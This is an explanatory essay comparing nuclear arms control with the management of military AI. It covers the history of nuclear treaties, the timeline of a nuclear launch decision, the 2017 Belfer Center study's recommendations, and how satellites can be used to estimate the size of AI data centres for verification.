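# Whether AI in weapons can be managed as nuclear weapons are, and whether AI can be kept out of nuclear command

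## What does it mean to manage a weapon technology as nuclear weapons are managed?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Only North Korea ever joined a treaty that forbade it to have them, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003. No general ban binds the others, and since 1945 governments have relied on partial measures. They keep weapon designs secret, submit nuclear material to inspection, restrict tests, cap the number of deployed weapons and put locks on the weapons. Some officials and scholars now propose to manage artificial intelligence (AI) in warfare similarly, limiting and steering it without a general ban. Others ask for a narrower rule that would keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

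### The attempt at international control

The earliest proposals went much further than management. In early 1946 a board of consultants to the US government, following the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, recommended an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, this body would have had a worldwide monopoly in most major areas of atomic energy, with ownership rights over the plants and materials needed for a bomb. The board had more faith in taking the dangerous work away from nations than in inspecting national programmes.

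Bernard Baruch, the US negotiator, presented the scheme to the United Nations on June 14, 1946, with one major change. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention prohibiting the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons. Enforcement measures would follow only after states had put the ban into effect. The dispute was largely about whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States insisted on having controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union refused to discuss controls until the bombs were gone. Neither side had changed its position when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on December 31, 1946. The Soviet Union abstained, and within weeks the plan had no real chance of taking effect.

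How much this failure proves is debatable. The Department of Energy's historians stress that Soviet diplomats never showed any intention of negotiating seriously. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. They called the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it, and found that the US administration had also given up hope by mid-1946. If neither government was really bargaining, we can learn little from the episode about whether an international authority could have worked. It does show that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon could adopt, as official policy, a plan to surrender that monopoly, which few people would have predicted. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that the Soviet side remains thinly documented.

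The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

### The tools that states built instead

The first method of control was secrecy. A law President Truman signed in August 1946 put most nuclear information under federal control and cut off even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Britain then built its own, so secrecy delayed it by a few years at most. Export controls extended the same idea from knowledge to equipment. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common conditions for selling nuclear goods.

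The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a bargain between two groups of states. Those without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The five that had tested a weapon before 1967 promise to pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the first promise by keeping accounts of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The method works because a bomb requires this material, and producing it takes large, specialised plants. In 1992, samples that the inspectors took in North Korea did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated, but the inspectors had no means of correcting the discrepancy. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

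Test bans make it harder for a state to develop new designs with confidence. A 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left underground tests legal. A comprehensive ban followed in 1996 and has never entered into force, though its worldwide network of monitoring stations is operating. Small explosions are difficult for the network to detect. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China in a 2026 speech (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*) of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020 and concealing it by "decoupling", which muffles the seismic signal. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, reported that US officials cited a signal from one of the network's primary stations but did not specify the explosive yield. The United States made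 the accusation more than five years after the alleged test and a few months after threatening to resume its own testing.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range, or "strategic", weapons in SALT I in 1972. The last such agreement was New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could deploy no more than 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each could also carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile or submarine base, inspectors could choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each carry a warhead back through the atmosphere. The host could cover these to protect the design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile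 left its factory at Votkinsk, so US satellite analysts knew when to look.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* (2020), the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications by April 2020. But together they had removed only 638 warheads from deployment since 2011, less than 8 percent of their combined stockpiles. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

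Hotlines, by contrast, are meant to stop a misunderstanding from becoming a war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the next year the two governments set up a direct teletype link. In the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that US aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help an American ship. Such channels depend on political goodwill. The United States and Russia suspended their high-level military dialogue in 2021 and did not agree to restore it until February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

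Finally, engineers built controls into the weapons. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by a higher authority. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s to weapons it kept in Europe, where it feared theft and unauthorised use. A state can adopt them without a treaty or inspectors. They do not protect against a mistaken order from someone entitled to the code.

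### The end of New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no bilateral treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva the next day that the treaty "and its central limits have expired". *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) took the same legal position, that the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations" under the treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres (2026), in *Statement by the Secretary-General*, observed that this was the first time in more than half a century that the world had no binding limits on the two countries' strategic arsenals.

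The treaty had been failing for some time. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both governments said they would still keep to its numerical limits, so the limits remained in place for almost six years after inspections stopped.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's ceilings for another year, and the United States never formally replied. DiNanno said this was because the treaty had come to cover the wrong things. It did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which he said numbered in the thousands, and it covered "exactly zero" Chinese weapons while China was quickly expanding its arsenal. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that China refused to join disarmament talks and argued that the two largest powers should cut first.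 Russia's foreign minister said the following February that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

On November 19, 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint text, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no ceilings, inspections or date for talks.

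### What the tools achieved

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the tools. Many states had other reasons to forgo nuclear weapons, such as the cost of a programme or the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, and the largest cuts came as the Cold War ended. Even so, the two governments that let New START lapse both conceded that parts of it had worked. DiNanno acknowledged that data exchanges and inspections had provided some verification, and the Russian Foreign Ministry credited the treaty with discouraging an arms race. Each was defending its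 own conduct at the time, so these concessions are more credible than the accusations that accompanied them.

The failures are easier to identify. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired weapons outside it. North Korea joined, broke the rules and left. DiNanno recalled the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 argument that catching a violation matters only if the violator then suffers political or military consequences. On this view, a control system needs such consequences as well as inspection, and they have usually been missing when a state was determined to acquire nuclear weapons.

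### How a nuclear decision is made

The tools above limit which weapons exist and who can use them. States use a separate system, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. NC3 consists of sensors, people, procedures and communication links. Early warning is the part of NC3 that uses satellites, radars and analysts to detect and assess a possible missile attack.

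A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. The table gives the American sequence for the 30-minute case. The procedures are secret, and the times are rough figures like those former officers and officials have given in public.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
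| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of the missile engines; radars confirm the track later in the flight | About 1 minute for satellites |
| Assessment | Early-warning officers judge whether the signal is a real attack | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Conference | Commanders and advisers reach the president, describe the attack and set out the options | Several minutes, with perhaps 6 or fewer for the decision itself |
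| Order | The president proves his identity with a code and chooses an option; officers turn it into a short coded message | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Transmission | Crews receive the message, check that it is authentic and launch | 1 to 2 minutes for land-based missiles, about 15 for submarines |

The pressure to launch quickly comes mostly from land-based missiles. They sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows, so a president who wants to use them before they are destroyed must act while the incoming warheads are still in the air. Submarines at sea would survive the attack, so a president could wait and respond with those. The short deadline therefore depends partly on how a state chooses to arrange its forces and plans to use them. It also leaves very little time to question a false warning.

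### What "AI in weapons" covers

Most military AI does not fire weapons. Some of it analyses images, such as by marking vehicles in more drone footage than a human team could watch. Some of it helps with planning, such as by matching targets to available aircraft or predicting when an engine will need repair. Decision support is the general term for software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human who decides.

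Autonomous weapons are at the far end. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action. They are older than modern AI. The Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, the 2017 Harvard study that argued for managing military AI, dates partly autonomous military systems to at least the Second World War. Torpedoes of that period could steer themselves towards the sound of a ship's propellers. Software can now recognise a wider range of things and make more decisions.

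Many proposals for restraint call for a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. A system can meet this requirement even if that person has little time to decide and sees only evidence that the software has already sorted.

### Three goals that are easy to confuse

People who want limits on military AI may be asking for quite different things. A ban would forbid armed forces to use AI at all, much as Gromyko's convention would have forbidden nuclear weapons. It would have to cover software that schedules repairs as well as autonomous drones, and military AI software often has civilian uses too.

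Managing military AI means accepting that armed forces will have it and trying to make it safer and less destabilising, through testing, export controls, agreed limits or direct communication lines between commanders. Similar measures are used to manage nuclear weapons, and the record for AI would presumably be similarly mixed. A single accident or violation would not show that management had failed, just as North Korea's bomb did not make the Non-Proliferation Treaty worthless.

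Keeping AI out of one function is a narrower aim. The 1963 test ban is a fair parallel, since it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but still allowed them underground. The function that matters most here is the decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast discussion, the former US official Chris McGuire called it "profoundly wrong" to describe the aim as "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications). He expects AI to bring large benefits in early warning and detection, and wants only the decision to use the weapons to be reserved for the president. A state could follow that rule while software assembled most of the information the president saw in the few minutes available to decide.

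## What did the 2017 Harvard study conclude?

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote the Belfer Center study for Jason Matheny, then director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services. It appeared in July 2017, and its conclusions were advice to the government, not official policy. The study is 132 pages long and covers many subjects besides weapons, such as forged video and the effect of automation on jobs, but it has only one sentence on AI in nuclear command.

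### The thesis

The 2017 Harvard study's central claim was that future progress in AI could make it a transformative technology for national security, "on a par with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computers, and biotech". The study also claimed, more modestly, that machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, could already automate laborious work such as analysing satellite images and defending computer networks.

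The Belfer Center study used "transformative" to describe a technology's effect on the strategy, organisation, priorities and spending of the US national security community, not its destructiveness. Each of the four earlier technologies had changed these significantly, and the study compared AI with them in that respect. Computers meet this test as well as hydrogen bombs do, so someone could accept the thesis and still think that AI will never kill as many people as a nuclear war would.

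Allen and Chan were less consistent about how confident they were. In their summary, they first say AI has the "potential" to match the earlier technologies, then predict that future progress "will be at least equally impactful". Only the first claim could still be true if AI disappointed. Their evidence, mostly recent advances and plausible future uses, supports the first claim better.

Allen and Chan expected AI to change military power, intelligence and the economy. It would create new military capabilities and make existing ones affordable to more actors. A weak state or a terrorist group might turn commercial delivery drones into long-range precision weapons. They imagined a cheap drone with the range of a Canada goose, about 1,500 miles in a day, and asked how an aircraft carrier and its escorts would cope with millions of them. In intelligence, governments would have more sources for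 finding out the truth, but lying persuasively would become much easier. They also thought a new industrial revolution was possible, in which a small country with a lead in AI could become far more powerful than others with similar populations.

### How the press reported it

Some of the early news coverage emphasized the nuclear comparison most. In Wired's *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*, Simonite (2017) began with the failure to ban military aircraft, but wrote that the study concluded that the impact of technologies such as autonomous robots "could rival that of nuclear weapons". The Washington Times (2017) opened with the invention of nuclear arms and added that AI "ultimately could destroy humanity". Allen and Chan had raised that possibility only for general AI and superintelligence, hypothetical systems that would equal or surpass people at most kinds of thinking, and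 they called the idea speculative but plausible. The newspaper mentioned the comparison with aircraft only further down, and it did not mention their proposals on treaties or nuclear command. By contrast, Nextgov's *Now Is the Time to Think About How Artificial Intelligence Will Change* (2017) left out the nuclear comparison and concentrated on war games and investment.

The four technologies have been controlled very differently. Most states have renounced biological weapons by treaty, while almost every armed force uses military aircraft. Allen and Chan took their main conclusion about arms races from aircraft, but a reader who remembers only the nuclear comparison may assume that they wanted inspectors and warhead limits for AI.

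### Four cases and a scorecard

Allen and Chan compared the study's four historical cases (nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) on five dimensions: destructive potential, cost, complexity, dual-use potential (how useful a technology is for both civilian and military purposes) and the difficulty of monitoring what others are doing with the technology. They then rated AI on the same dimensions.

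Each of these affects what a government can do. If a weapon is expensive and complicated, few states can build it and exporters can withhold the equipment. If a technology has many civilian uses, restricting it also hurts businesses and researchers. If outsiders cannot see what a state has built, that state can break an agreement with little fear of discovery. A bomb programme is relatively easy to control on several of these counts because it needs large plants and rare materials, whereas a cyber weapon is software that can be copied for almost nothing.

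Allen and Chan also graded how well the US government had managed each technology against three goals: preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful use and limiting catastrophic risk. For nuclear technology, they gave the government a partial success on leadership and peaceful use, and a partial failure on catastrophic risk.

These grades fit the history. The United States built the bomb first, but its monopoly lasted only four years, and Soviet spies in the wartime bomb programme helped end it. Civilian reactors eventually supplied about a fifth of American electricity, far less than their promoters hoped in the 1950s. No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, but American bombers carrying nuclear weapons crashed several times during the Cold War, and parts of the armed forces resisted fitting locks to the weapons.

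The grade for catastrophic risk, a partial failure, is the most debatable. It makes sense if the grader counts dangers that the government ran and happened to survive, as well as outcomes. Someone who looked only at outcomes might call the policy a success, since there has been no nuclear war and no accidental nuclear explosion. Counting the dangers too seems the better standard, because a reckless policy can go decades without a disaster by luck. But it requires judging how close the accidents came to disaster, and two people with the same records could disagree.

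The goals reflect one country's interests. A Soviet analyst would not have counted American leadership as an achievement. Leadership can also conflict with safety, for instance when a government rushes a poorly tested weapon into service to stay ahead of a rival. Allen and Chan's choice of goals is understandable because they were writing for an American agency, but it makes their "management" mainly something a state does for its own benefit. Arms control, in which rivals accept limits together, is only one part of it.

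Allen and Chan thought the US government had partly failed at the goal most relevant to preventing a nuclear war. That is also a reason for caution about managing AI as governments have managed nuclear weapons.

### Lessons for a government facing a new technology

One of the five lessons Allen and Chan drew from their cases was that radical changes in technology lead governments to consider radical policies. They expected some governments to adopt extraordinary measures on AI, perhaps as radical as those officials considered in the early nuclear decades, such as the American plan to hand atomic energy to an international authority. This prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't help a government tell good radical ideas from bad ones.

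Another lesson was that government must both promote and restrain commercial activity. As an example of too little restraint, the Belfer Center study gives the Nene, a jet engine that Britain allowed Rolls-Royce to sell to the Soviet Union soon after the Second World War. Soviet engineers copied it, and the copy powered the MiG-15 fighters that American pilots faced in the Korean War. But Allen and Chan also regarded the size of the American digital industry as an enormous advantage, and did not want the government to damage it. Private funding for AI already far exceeded government funding, so officials had much less control over AI than their predecessors had over the bomb, which the government had paid for and built.

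Allen and Chan found that officials in all four cases faced trade-offs between safety and performance. Results improved when the government created an organisation with safety as its formal task. Such an organisation needed money, skilled people and enough authority "to win bureaucratic fights". This is the most practical of the lessons, since a government can act on it without anyone else's agreement. However, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the new body, because governments often set up safety bodies after a frightening accident, when everyone involved is already being more careful.

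Allen and Chan also argued that a country's interests change as a technology changes. The United States developed biological weapons aggressively but later gave them up because, in their account, the weapons were becoming cheaper and simpler. A cheap weapon of mass destruction helps weak states more than strong ones, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. They concluded that Washington should consider how to shape the cost and complexity of military AI and whether it favours attack or defence. They cited stealth aircraft as an example of targeted investment that had produced a lasting advantage.

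Allen himself soon gave a reason to doubt that AI would resemble stealth technology. Answering questions from the public on Reddit, he said stealth was so expensive and complicated that "nobody else can do it", whereas AI "might be cheap and easy and widely available". According to Nextgov, he thought widely available AI could make stealth and other prized American technologies obsolete. If so, biological weapons may be the better precedent, and the United States would have a selfish reason to seek restraint on the AI weapons that are cheapest and easiest to copy.

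### From prevention to management

The remaining lesson was that arms races are "sometimes unavoidable, but they can be managed". Allen and Chan based it on aircraft, which the great powers tried to keep out of war in 1899, without lasting success. They expected the uses of AI in warfare and espionage to be just as irresistible, so they concluded that "preventing expanded military use of AI is likely impossible". Instead of outright bans, they wrote, "the more modest goal of safe and effective technology management must be pursued".

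Management in this sense included investing in AI as well as restricting it. Allen told Simonite that militaries around the world had "essentially come to the same conclusion", that AI was too powerful to resist. The study gave some evidence of this, citing Russian plans to have 30 percent of combat forces remotely controlled or autonomous by 2030 and the Islamic State's use of drones, according to The Washington Times.

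Allen and Chan doubted only that anyone could stop the "expanded" use of AI by armed forces, which were already using it in 2017. States could still agree to forbid particular uses. Allen and Chan also called outright bans of "AI applications" unrealistic, which, taken literally, would rule out a ban on even one application. But they then asked officials to look for applications to restrict by treaty, so they were probably rejecting a ban on military AI as a whole.

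Allen and Chan's conclusion also depends heavily on their choice of precedent. The history of aircraft suggests that states cannot resist a useful weapon, but the history of biological weapons, which the study also covers, suggests that they sometimes can, at least when they have little need of it. Allen and Chan could reply that AI is closer to aircraft because it is useful for so many military tasks. That is a good argument about AI in general, but it is less convincing for any single use. Software that sorts drone footage saves an army a lot of labour, but it is much less obvious what a state would gain from software that can launch nuclear missiles.

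Even if a ban is impossible, milder measures may fail too. Support for management has to come from the historical cases, and the nuclear record on catastrophic risk was a partial failure. Allen and Chan did not show that management would be enough, so "must be pursued" is best read as a claim that it is the best option left.

### The recommendations

The Belfer Center study ends with 11 recommendations, grouped under the same three goals that Allen and Chan had used to grade the past.

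| Goal | What Allen and Chan recommended |
|---|---|
| Preserve US technological leadership | 1. Hold war games focused on AI |
| | 2. Fund long-term strategic analysis of AI |
| | 3. Favour research that offers lasting advantages and reduces key risks |
| | 4. Invest heavily in "counter-AI" capabilities for attack and defence |
| Support peaceful use | 5. Increase funding for basic AI research |
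| | 6. Ask industry for information on dual-use AI |
| | 7. Give more resources to In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that links intelligence agencies with technology companies |
| Manage catastrophic risks | 8. Study which AI applications to restrict by treaty |
| | 9. Set up AI safety organisations in the Defense Department and the intelligence community |
| | 10. Fund research on fail-safe AI and on safety features that improve performance |
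| | 11. Explore technical ways to counter AI-enabled forgery |

All of the recommendations were for American agencies, and only Recommendation 8 would lead to an agreement with other governments. Even that one, in the full text, only called for the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the State Department to study what AI applications, "if any", the United States should seek to restrict. The Belfer Center's web summary omits both the Defense Department and the words "if any". The Defense Department matters because it would have to follow any restriction, so a treaty it had no part in planning would be unlikely to get far. The words "if any" matter because they allow the officials to conclude that no treaty is worth having.

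Recommendation 9, on safety organisations, follows from the lesson about safety but is narrower. In the lesson, Allen and Chan suggested that the United States consider organisations to promote safety across all government and commercial AI. The recommendation covers only the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

Recommendation 10 is that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, fund two kinds of work. The first is fail-safe technology, which puts a system into a harmless state when something goes wrong. The Pentagon already had a rule of this type when Allen and Chan wrote. Its 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, required designers of certain semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to ensure that a weapon that lost its radio link could not go on to choose new targets for itself.

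The other kind of work would improve safety and performance together. Commanders have a reason to resist a safety feature that makes a weapon slower or less reliable, as some did with nuclear locks, but not one that also makes the weapon work better. For example, a weapon whose target-recognition software detects when an identification is uncertain should attack fewer wrong targets and waste less ammunition. But some safety measures will always reduce performance. Asking a person to confirm an attack takes time however good the software is, and a president facing a nuclear warning may have only a few minutes.

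### The sentence on nuclear command

Recommendation 8 uses an AI "dead man's switch" for nuclear weapons as an example of what states might agree to forbid. A dead man's switch, also called a dead hand, would launch nuclear weapons, or pass on the authority to launch them, if an attack killed the country's leaders. A state might want one to convince its enemies that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation.

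A ban on dead man's switches is a sensible first candidate for a treaty, because a mistake would do enormous harm and a state whose submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate would lose little by giving up the idea. But the ban would cover only a small part of nuclear command. It would not cover an AI system that judged an attack to be real and launched missiles while the president was still alive, which would be at least as dangerous. Nor would it cover software that assesses warnings or proposes options to the president. It is unclear whether Allen and Chan meant to include a system that only passes launch authority to surviving officers, who would then decide for themselves.

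Part of the difficulty is that the study had no working definition of human control. It described American policy as always keeping a human "in the loop". The Department of Defense directive was looser, calling for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allowed some weapons that select their own targets to go through the normal approval process, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, as long as those systems did not select people as targets. The directive did not forbid other autonomous weapons, but it required three senior officials to approve them before development and again before fielding.

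Allen later corrected others for a mistake that his own study had also contained. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), he wrote that an army colonel and a four-star general were wrong to believe that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision. The policy had no such requirement, he wrote, and never included the phrase "human in the loop".

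The distinction matters especially for a dead man's switch. If human control means that a person must approve each launch, a fully automatic switch violates it. If it means only an appropriate level of human judgment, a government could argue that its leaders already exercised that judgment when they set the conditions for a launch. Two states could therefore sign a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control and disagree about whether it allowed the one system that Allen and Chan wanted to rule out.

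Allen and Chan also did not explain how one state could check that another was keeping such a promise, although the difficulty of monitoring was one of their five dimensions. New START's inspectors could count the casings on a missile even when covers hid the design. The inspectors could not have checked in the same way whether a computer needed a person's approval before it sent a launch order. The software would be among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and engineers could change it after the inspectors had left. A promise might still be useful without inspection if each government thought a dead man's switch would endanger its own country. Allen and Chan may have had something like this in mind, but they did not make that argument.

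## How much is AI like nuclear weapons as a thing to control?

Allen and Chan rated AI high on three of their five dimensions: destructive potential, dual-use potential and difficulty of monitoring. They rated its cost and complexity "diverse, but potentially low", and called this combination a possible "worst-case scenario". Nuclear weapons are at least as destructive, but most of the other dimensions make them easier to control.

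These ratings treat AI as one thing, but two kinds of AI now differ so much that they need separate ratings. Large general models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained in data centres on enormous amounts of text and images and can do many jobs. An armed force might use one to summarise intelligence reports. Small models that run on a chip aboard a drone or missile do a single job, such as recognising a tank in a camera image.

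### Destructive potential

One nuclear warhead can destroy a city. AI does damage only through the weapons it steers or the people who act on its output. A small model makes a drone more likely to hit its target, but the damage from each hit depends on the explosive charge. Drones could approach the effect of nuclear weapons only in very large numbers, like the swarms that Allen and Chan imagined. The harm from a large general model depends on what people connect it to and how far they trust it, and experts disagree widely about the worst case. A "high" rating for AI is defensible, but it is a forecast, whereas the same rating for nuclear weapons rests on the destruction of two cities in August 1945 and on hundreds of tests.

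Governments have to agree that a danger exists before they accept limits on it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them note that nothing has produced a consensus on the risks of AI comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

Even so, states do not give up a weapon just because it is terrible. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a country's desire for arms control depends on how it weighs a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness". Nearly all states have banned chemical weapons, yet nine have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive but also far more useful to them. By this standard, small models that guide drones are poor candidates for a ban.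 They have obvious military value, and an explosion is no more horrible when software chooses the target, though many people object to letting software make that choice.

### Cost and complexity

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of its money went to producing plutonium and enriched uranium, which is still the hardest step for a new nuclear state. By contrast, Allen and Chan thought that small teams could build powerful AI capabilities for less than $1 million.

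That figure is now far too low for the strongest general models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute, or processing power, behind the most notable models had grown about fourfold each year since 2010. The leading supercomputers had more than 100,000 specialised chips and cost billions of dollars. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment (its methods are described in its *Methodology*). At that rate, $1 million buys 26 kilowatts, or roughly a quarter of one modern server rack.

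OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That is more than the cost of a single model, since a company uses the same chips to train later models and to serve customers. But a state that wanted to train a leading model from scratch would need a similar site, or access to someone else's.

The $1 million estimate is much more plausible for a team that starts from an existing model. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Some developers publish their weights, so a small team can download a model, adapt it to military documents and run it on a few servers. By contrast, a state that steals a nuclear warhead design still has to produce the plutonium.

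Small models inside weapons are cheaper still. Free autopilot software for drones and free image-recognition models have been available for more than a decade, and an engineer with one good graphics card can retrain a model to recognise military vehicles. The expensive work comes later, when a manufacturer makes the weapon resist jamming, tests it and produces it in quantity. Allen and Chan's estimate is therefore about right for the software but too low for a reliable weapon.

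The equipment behind frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) may be harder to make than a bomb. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), expect this concentration to be temporary because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up. They add that slightly less advanced expertise is spreading quickly. An ordinary commercial chip is enough for a drone that needs to recognise a tank.

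### Civilian uses

Civilian nuclear technology is valuable but has a narrow range of uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and inspectors can visit the limited number of plants that handle fissile material. Allen and Chan were right to give AI a high dual-use rating in 2017, and that is clearer now. CNAS compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which armies also use but which no government would consider restricting as weapons.

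Military and civilian users often share the same large models. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. A limit on general models for military use would have to govern what people do with a model, because there may be no separate military version to count.

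Nuclear inspectors once faced a milder form of this problem. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. As Fujimoto and Benz recount, experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Someone inspecting AI chips has no comparable signal to measure, because the same chips can process hospital records and, hours later, a list of targets.

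Small models are less of a problem to control than their civilian origins suggest, because a government can restrict the weapon without restricting the software. A missile's image-recognition software may come from a company that makes farm equipment, but the missile has no civilian purpose. Cheap drones are harder to classify, since soldiers can attach explosives to commercial ones.

### Physical markers

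A nuclear programme can be detected because it needs reactors or enrichment plants, its material is radioactive, and its tests shake the ground. Allen and Chan wrote that AI development had few if any physical markers, which was close to true in 2017. That year, Google researchers trained the first transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, on eight graphics chips, too few to detect by satellite.

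Training the strongest models now takes buildings that are easy to see. Epoch AI's analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of rows of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, lines of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to work out how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the cooling capacity shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. The analysts then estimate the number of chips by dividing that power by the amount needed for each chip of the type the owner most likely uses.

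In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that a site Huawei operates at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, worth about $6.4 billion and equal in capacity to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The analysts judged when each building had started work from traces of colour that spinning fans leave in satellite images, and in one case also from the cars parked in front. They checked their power estimate against the capacity of the substation and the backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

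The same method has also revealed an owner's exaggeration. On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later, Epoch AI disputed this with a satellite image showing enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026).

For arms control, however, these are easy cases. Huawei and Musk had both publicised their sites, so Epoch AI only had to measure them, not find them. Musk also exaggerated, whereas a state breaking a treaty would understate what it had. To do so, it would have to hide its cooling equipment, which is difficult because the heat has to escape outdoors. Epoch AI's analysts therefore consider the popular comparison of AI development to the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt", because an AI project on this scale is much harder to keep secret.

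Epoch AI's figures also have wide margins. It expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once credited a Microsoft building with an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. As of December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, but the true share could plausibly be from 30 to 79 percent. Coverage has still grown quickly. When the project launched in late 2025, the 13 American sites it tracked held about 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Many of the missing sites are probably small, under 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings show no obvious cooling fans from outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. An intelligence agency would have better images and other sources, but when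 monitoring another country it could not count on the kind of public building permits that help Epoch AI in the United States.

The size of a data centre does not show what its owner does with it. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a site, let alone whether the chips are training a targeting system or answering customers' questions. The user may also be in another country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s. About 1 million of these are foreign chips that Chinese customers use remotely, so a count of data centres on Chinese soil would miss more than a fifth of the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

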